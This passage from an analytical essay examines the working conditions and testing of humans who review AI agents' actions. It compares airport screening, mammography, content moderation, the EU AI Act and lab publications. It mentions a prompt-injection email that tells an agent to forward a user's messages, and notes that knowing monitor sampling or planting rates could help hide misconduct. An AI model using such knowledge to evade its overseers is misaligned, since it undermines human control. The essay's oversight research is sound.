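The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 planted failures per group.

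That would be enough if 290 different people each judged one failure. Results from the same reviewer resemble each other, so 30 failures judged by one person provide less information than 30 judged by 30 people. If each reviewer judges m failures, the researchers have to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same reviewer. A ρ of 0.05 is a plausible guess. It corresponds to reviewers whose true hit rates average 80% with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

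| Scored failures per reviewer | Failures judged per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 10 | 420 | 42 |
| 30 | 710 | 24 |
| 100 | 1,730 | 17 |

If each reviewer judges 30 failures, the whole experiment needs about 48 reviewers. Giving each reviewer more failures soon stops reducing that number, because each group needs about 15 reviewers no matter how many items they judge.

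The failures also have to differ from each other. If the experiment reused only a handful, the result might hold only for those, as the range from 8% to 75% in the programming experiment suggests. Hossain and colleagues allowed for both problems by letting results vary between participants and between scenarios in their analysis, and this experiment could do the same.

Such a study would be expensive with full transcripts. At a failure rate of 2%, each reviewer would have to read 1,500 transcripts to encounter 30 scored failures. At 20 minutes per transcript, that takes 500 hours, so 48 reviewers at $100 an hour would cost $2.4 million. Approval requests that take half a minute each would need only 12.5 hours per reviewer and cost about $60,000 in total, so it makes sense to start with those. Studying them would also measure the fatigue curve that Turan had to assume. For little extra money,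 the researchers could run the company's monitoring software on the same failures to see whether the reviewers catch anything it misses.

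## What AI labs' plans and the law say about the reviewer's job

Employers can set rules before such an experiment is done, since other fields already have some. An EU regulation sets a limit, in minutes, on how long an airport screener may spend at the screen, and England's breast screening programme sets a minimum caseload. For AI agents, rules about when a person may step in are easier to find than rules about how long that person may work or how many problems they must catch.

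### Anthropic's advice to users

In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the reviewer is the user. Users can give each kind of action one of three settings: always allow, needs approval or block. A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but want to approve every invitation it sends. Anthropic acknowledges that some tasks involve dozens of actions and that when approval requests repeat, users "sometimes tune them out".

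Anthropic's remedy is Plan Mode, in which Claude sets out everything it intends to do before it starts. The user can edit the plan, approve it as a whole and still intervene later. This replaces dozens of decisions with one, and Anthropic finds that users mostly want a say over the overall strategy anyway. But a plan can't show what the agent will come across while carrying it out. Anthropic gives the example of an attack in which an email tells the agent to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. Someone approving a plan to "search the inbox" would see nothing wrong with the plan, because the agent would not yet have opened the email.

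Claude also decides for itself when to ask the user a question, and Anthropic trains it to pause when instructions are ambiguous. On complex tasks, Claude checks in roughly twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These questions direct people's attention to the doubts that the agent recognises, which is useful, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

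An engineering article from Anthropic discusses approval fatigue more bluntly and describes two broad ways to manage the risk from agents: supervising what they do and limiting the damage they could do. Limiting the damage makes the reviewer's misses less harmful, whatever their cause.

*Trustworthy agents in practice* specifies no session length, breaks, score or qualifications for the person who approves an agent's actions. This is unsurprising, because Anthropic does not employ its customers and can't set their hours. But it does control the software, so Claude could suggest a pause after a long run of approvals, or occasionally show a harmless test request and tell the user whether they caught it. The customer's employer would have to decide the rest.

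### What the labs publish about their own staff

AI companies control the hours of the employees who read flagged transcripts. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system for monitoring its internal coding agents that OpenAI disclosed in March. Software examined each session after it ended, including the agent's tool use and reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to reviewers from OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams.

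In its October account, OpenAI lists three ways to evaluate its monitoring: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Any of these could test the people as well as the software. Suppose a company plants one unannounced simulated attack in its reviewers' weekly queue of 50 transcripts. That 2% planting rate is within the 1–4% that airports typically use. After a year, the company would have 52 results. If the reviewers caught 80% of the attacks, their true hit rate would probably be between 69% and 91%.

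Such a drill would also measure the response. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, a person responded to the alert within minutes, but the run went on for hours. That would count as a success in a hit rate. An employer would need to time each step to find out whether the delay came from understanding the transcript, getting permission or finding a way to shut the agent down.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards by stage. Models stay in isolated environments during research, undergo alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them, and get protections against misuse and misalignment when customers use them. Rules for reviewers could follow the same stages. A second reviewer is hard to justify in an isolated environment, where approving a bad command may waste an afternoon, but could be warranted when the same command would run on a live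 system.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on controlling its AI systems, including monitoring and prevention. The section fills about one of the report's more than 90 pages, so it can only be a summary. These publications are not staff handbooks, so a company that publishes nothing about shifts or scores may still have strict internal rules on both.

### The Singapore Consensus

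*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the research that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider most urgent. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed as individuals. One concern is that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand the oversight or check that it works.

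This changes the reviewer's job from reading an agent's transcript to decide whether it did something wrong to checking whether an AI monitor overlooked anything. The reviewer therefore needs to see cases that the monitor did not flag. The Consensus calls for methods to verify oversight that companies have handed to AI systems. Planted errors are one such method, since they can test the monitor and the reviewer on the same cases.

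A companion report on agents lists ten principles for managing their risks. Three of them concern the reviewer directly: people should be able to interrupt an agent, understand what it is doing and oversee it. The evidence and practices behind some of the ten are more mature than those behind others.

Responsibility is also divided, because no single organisation can make an agent reliable. Developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects each control a part, so it can easily happen that no one takes responsibility for the reviewer's working conditions. For example, the developer builds the approval screen, but the deployer sets the reviewer's hours and may not know how many requests the agent will produce. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and call for stronger incentives and accountability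 as well as research. Breaks and second readers are also existing methods, and whether they are adopted depends on whether someone has a duty to pay for them.

### The rules side by side

The table compares four kinds of review. Its last column draws on *Trustworthy agents in practice* and on Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, which the next part explains. "Not stated in the documents read" means that none of these sources gives a rule, though AI companies may still have a practice of their own. Some entries in the other columns describe what happened at particular workplaces, because not every field has a general rule.

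| | Airport screening | Mammography | Content moderation | AI documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | Normally at most 20 minutes of continuous viewing in the EU | Readers in the English trial chose for themselves | Eight-hour shifts in India; a union federation wants at most one hour a day of the most disturbing content | Not stated in the documents read |
| Items per hour | About 320 to 420 images at two airports | About 50 to 65 women in the English trial | About 190 in India; up to 400 a day in Phoenix | Not stated in the documents read |
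| Breaks and rotation | At least ten minutes without images, on a break or at another post | Readers in the English trial chose for themselves | Two 15-minute breaks, half an hour for lunch and nine minutes of "wellness time" in Phoenix | Not stated in the documents read |
| Planting rate | Typically 1–4% of bags; the EU's limits were in an unpublished annex | A yearly test on a standard set of cases instead | Audits of 50 or 60 real decisions a week in Phoenix instead | Not stated in the documents read |
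| Minimum detection score | A minimum hit rate at many EU airports | Comparison with colleagues' results | 95% agreement with an auditor in Phoenix, 98% in Tampa | Not stated in the documents read |
| Second reader and blinding | A hand search or explosives test for suspicious bags | Two readers for every case in England; 16 of 46 centres hid the first verdict | An auditor, for a sample of decisions | Two people must separately confirm some biometric matches (AI Act) |
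| Qualification and retraining | Extra training and a test after a low score | At least 5,000 cases a year in England | Coaching and a remedial programme in Phoenix | "Competence, training and authority", with no retraining rule (AI Act) |
| Power to stop | Can hold a bag for further checks | Can ask for a recall, subject to arbitration if the other reader disagrees | Can remove a post | Users can intervene at any point (Anthropic); a "stop" button or similar (AI Act) |

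The older fields are strict about different things. Airports limit time at the screen, English breast screening pays for a second reader, and Facebook's contractors set accuracy targets. The airport limit of 20 minutes is law, whereas most of the moderation figures come from workers who spoke to journalists and researchers, not from the companies. AI labs are therefore not the only companies that publish little about reviewers' conditions.

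An AI company would do better to copy the procedures airports and content moderators use than to copy their numbers. Airports adopted the 20-minute limit on screening sessions without field evidence for it, and a 95% accuracy target can reward a moderator for missing rare violations. But an airport that inserts fake threats into its X-ray images can tell when its screeners start catching fewer of them, whether or not 20 minutes is the right session length.

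The AI documents are clearest on the power to stop an agent, which Passi and Singh say is the part of oversight that builders find easiest to supply. A reviewer can stop an agent with a button, but needs time, knowledge and attention to notice that it should be stopped.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk. An agent that repairs code for a software company usually would not, even if it could delete the company's database. Much of the work described so far therefore falls outside Article 14.

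Where the article applies, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
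- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

These requirements describe what overseers must be able to do, but none of them sets a level of performance. For example, a provider could make overseers aware of automation bias through a manual and a training course, but the overseers might still fail to resist it. Even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong advice in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

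Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act does not define "support", which could reasonably include enough time and regular breaks.

More precise rules could become binding through a system's instructions for use. A provider can build oversight measures into its system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and it must describe them in the instructions, which deployers have to follow. A provider could therefore state, for example, that one person should handle no more than 30 requests an hour, if its tests supported that limit. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out these measures, so they might dispute an instruction about shifts. A provider may also prefer not to advertise how much supervision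 its product needs.

### The two-person rule for biometric systems

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner's face.

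This resembles double reading, but both checkers must agree before anything happens, so it mainly protects people from false matches. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, the earlier formula for two readers implies that both will confirm 4% when their errors are independent and 12% when they have a correlation of 0.5.

The pair also rejects more true matches than a single checker would. If each checker confirms 90% of true matches, both confirm 81% when their errors are independent and about 86% when the correlation is 0.5. That tradeoff makes sense when a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, like the one in Detroit. The equivalent for reviewers of agents is to require two people to approve an action, so that either can block it. Requiring both to agree before they could stop a dangerous action would be a poor design.

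How much the rule achieves will depend on what "separately" means in practice. The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and suggests that it could be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. But a log of two clicks doesn't show that the second person reached an independent judgement unless the software also hid the first person's verdict from them. EU or national law can also lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate, and these are some of the settings in which a false match does the most harm.

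### When the duties begin

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Under that timetable, no provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules once they apply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

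The delay gives standards bodies time to fill in some details. CEN and CENELEC, which write European technical standards, have been working on one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, authorities presume that any system meeting it also meets the corresponding parts of the Act, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. A standard that required tests of overseers' hit rates could therefore matter more than the wording of Article 14.

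### Guidance that goes further

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, goes further than the Act by suggesting that organisations test reviewers with planted errors. Its guidance on auditing AI calls this "mystery shopping". The organisation gives a reviewer deliberately misleading data that should lead a careful person to disagree with the AI, and checks whether they do. The office also warns that a decision may count as fully automated if the human reviewer routinely agrees with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

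The guidance concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and suggests the test without requiring it. But the test also works well for reviewing AI agents. An employer could plant a request that an agent has no authority to make, and see whether the reviewer refuses it.

Singapore's government published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to choose checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as one that is irreversible. It also recommends training people to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works. This covers more of the reviewer's job than a stop button does, but organisations must still decide how many errors an audit should include and what score is good enough.

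### Why labs might publish so little

Companies can have a good reason to keep details about their reviewers' work secret. Anyone who knew how often a company planted errors, or which transcripts it never sent to a person, could more easily hide misconduct. AI models might learn these details from public documents in their training data. Airport authorities have withheld information for a similar reason.

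But the EU publishes its limit on screeners' hours while keeping its planting rates secret, so a regulator can disclose one without the other. A break schedule is also less useful to an attacker than some of what Anthropic has already disclosed, such as the share of traffic that one of its monitors samples. Although security is a convincing reason to withhold a test's answers, it is a weak reason to withhold whether the test exists.

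Companies can also share sensitive details without publishing them. Singh (2026) reports in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will give external evaluators roughly the same access as their own staff. OpenAI also supports the part of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, that would require independent verification. An evaluator with that access could inspect reviewers' scores, watch an unannounced drill and publish only a judgement. The access would be less useful if evaluators examined only the models and monitors and not the human reviewers.

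Fast change is a better excuse for leaving out numbers, but OpenAI could still have published figures about its reviewers with a date on each. Its published monitoring system grew from a review of finished sessions in March to four automated layers in October, and it published descriptions of both. A minimum hit rate from the spring could have been meaningless by autumn, because reviewers were receiving different cases. Some rules would stay current for longer. For example, a company could promise to test its reviewers after every major model release without saying in advance which failures it would plant.

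The labs may think that people matter less once software does most of the monitoring, and a team that reads about 50 transcripts a week hardly needs a 20-minute limit. But a serious incident can produce thousands of flags at once. Rules on shifts and handovers would be most useful then, when a company has the least time to write them.

A small workload also doesn't ensure that reviewers are accurate. When people read fewer transcripts, each judgement matters more. Heavy reliance on software may justify having no published limit on hours, but it strengthens the case for measuring hit rates, because the few readings people do are the main human check on the whole system.

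Some companies may also have no figures to publish, since Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the people at the end of the monitoring chain. Outsiders cannot tell a company that keeps its reviewers' scores confidential from one that has never measured them. A company could show which it is, without revealing the scores, by stating whether it tests its reviewers, when it last did so and whether anyone outside the company has seen the results.
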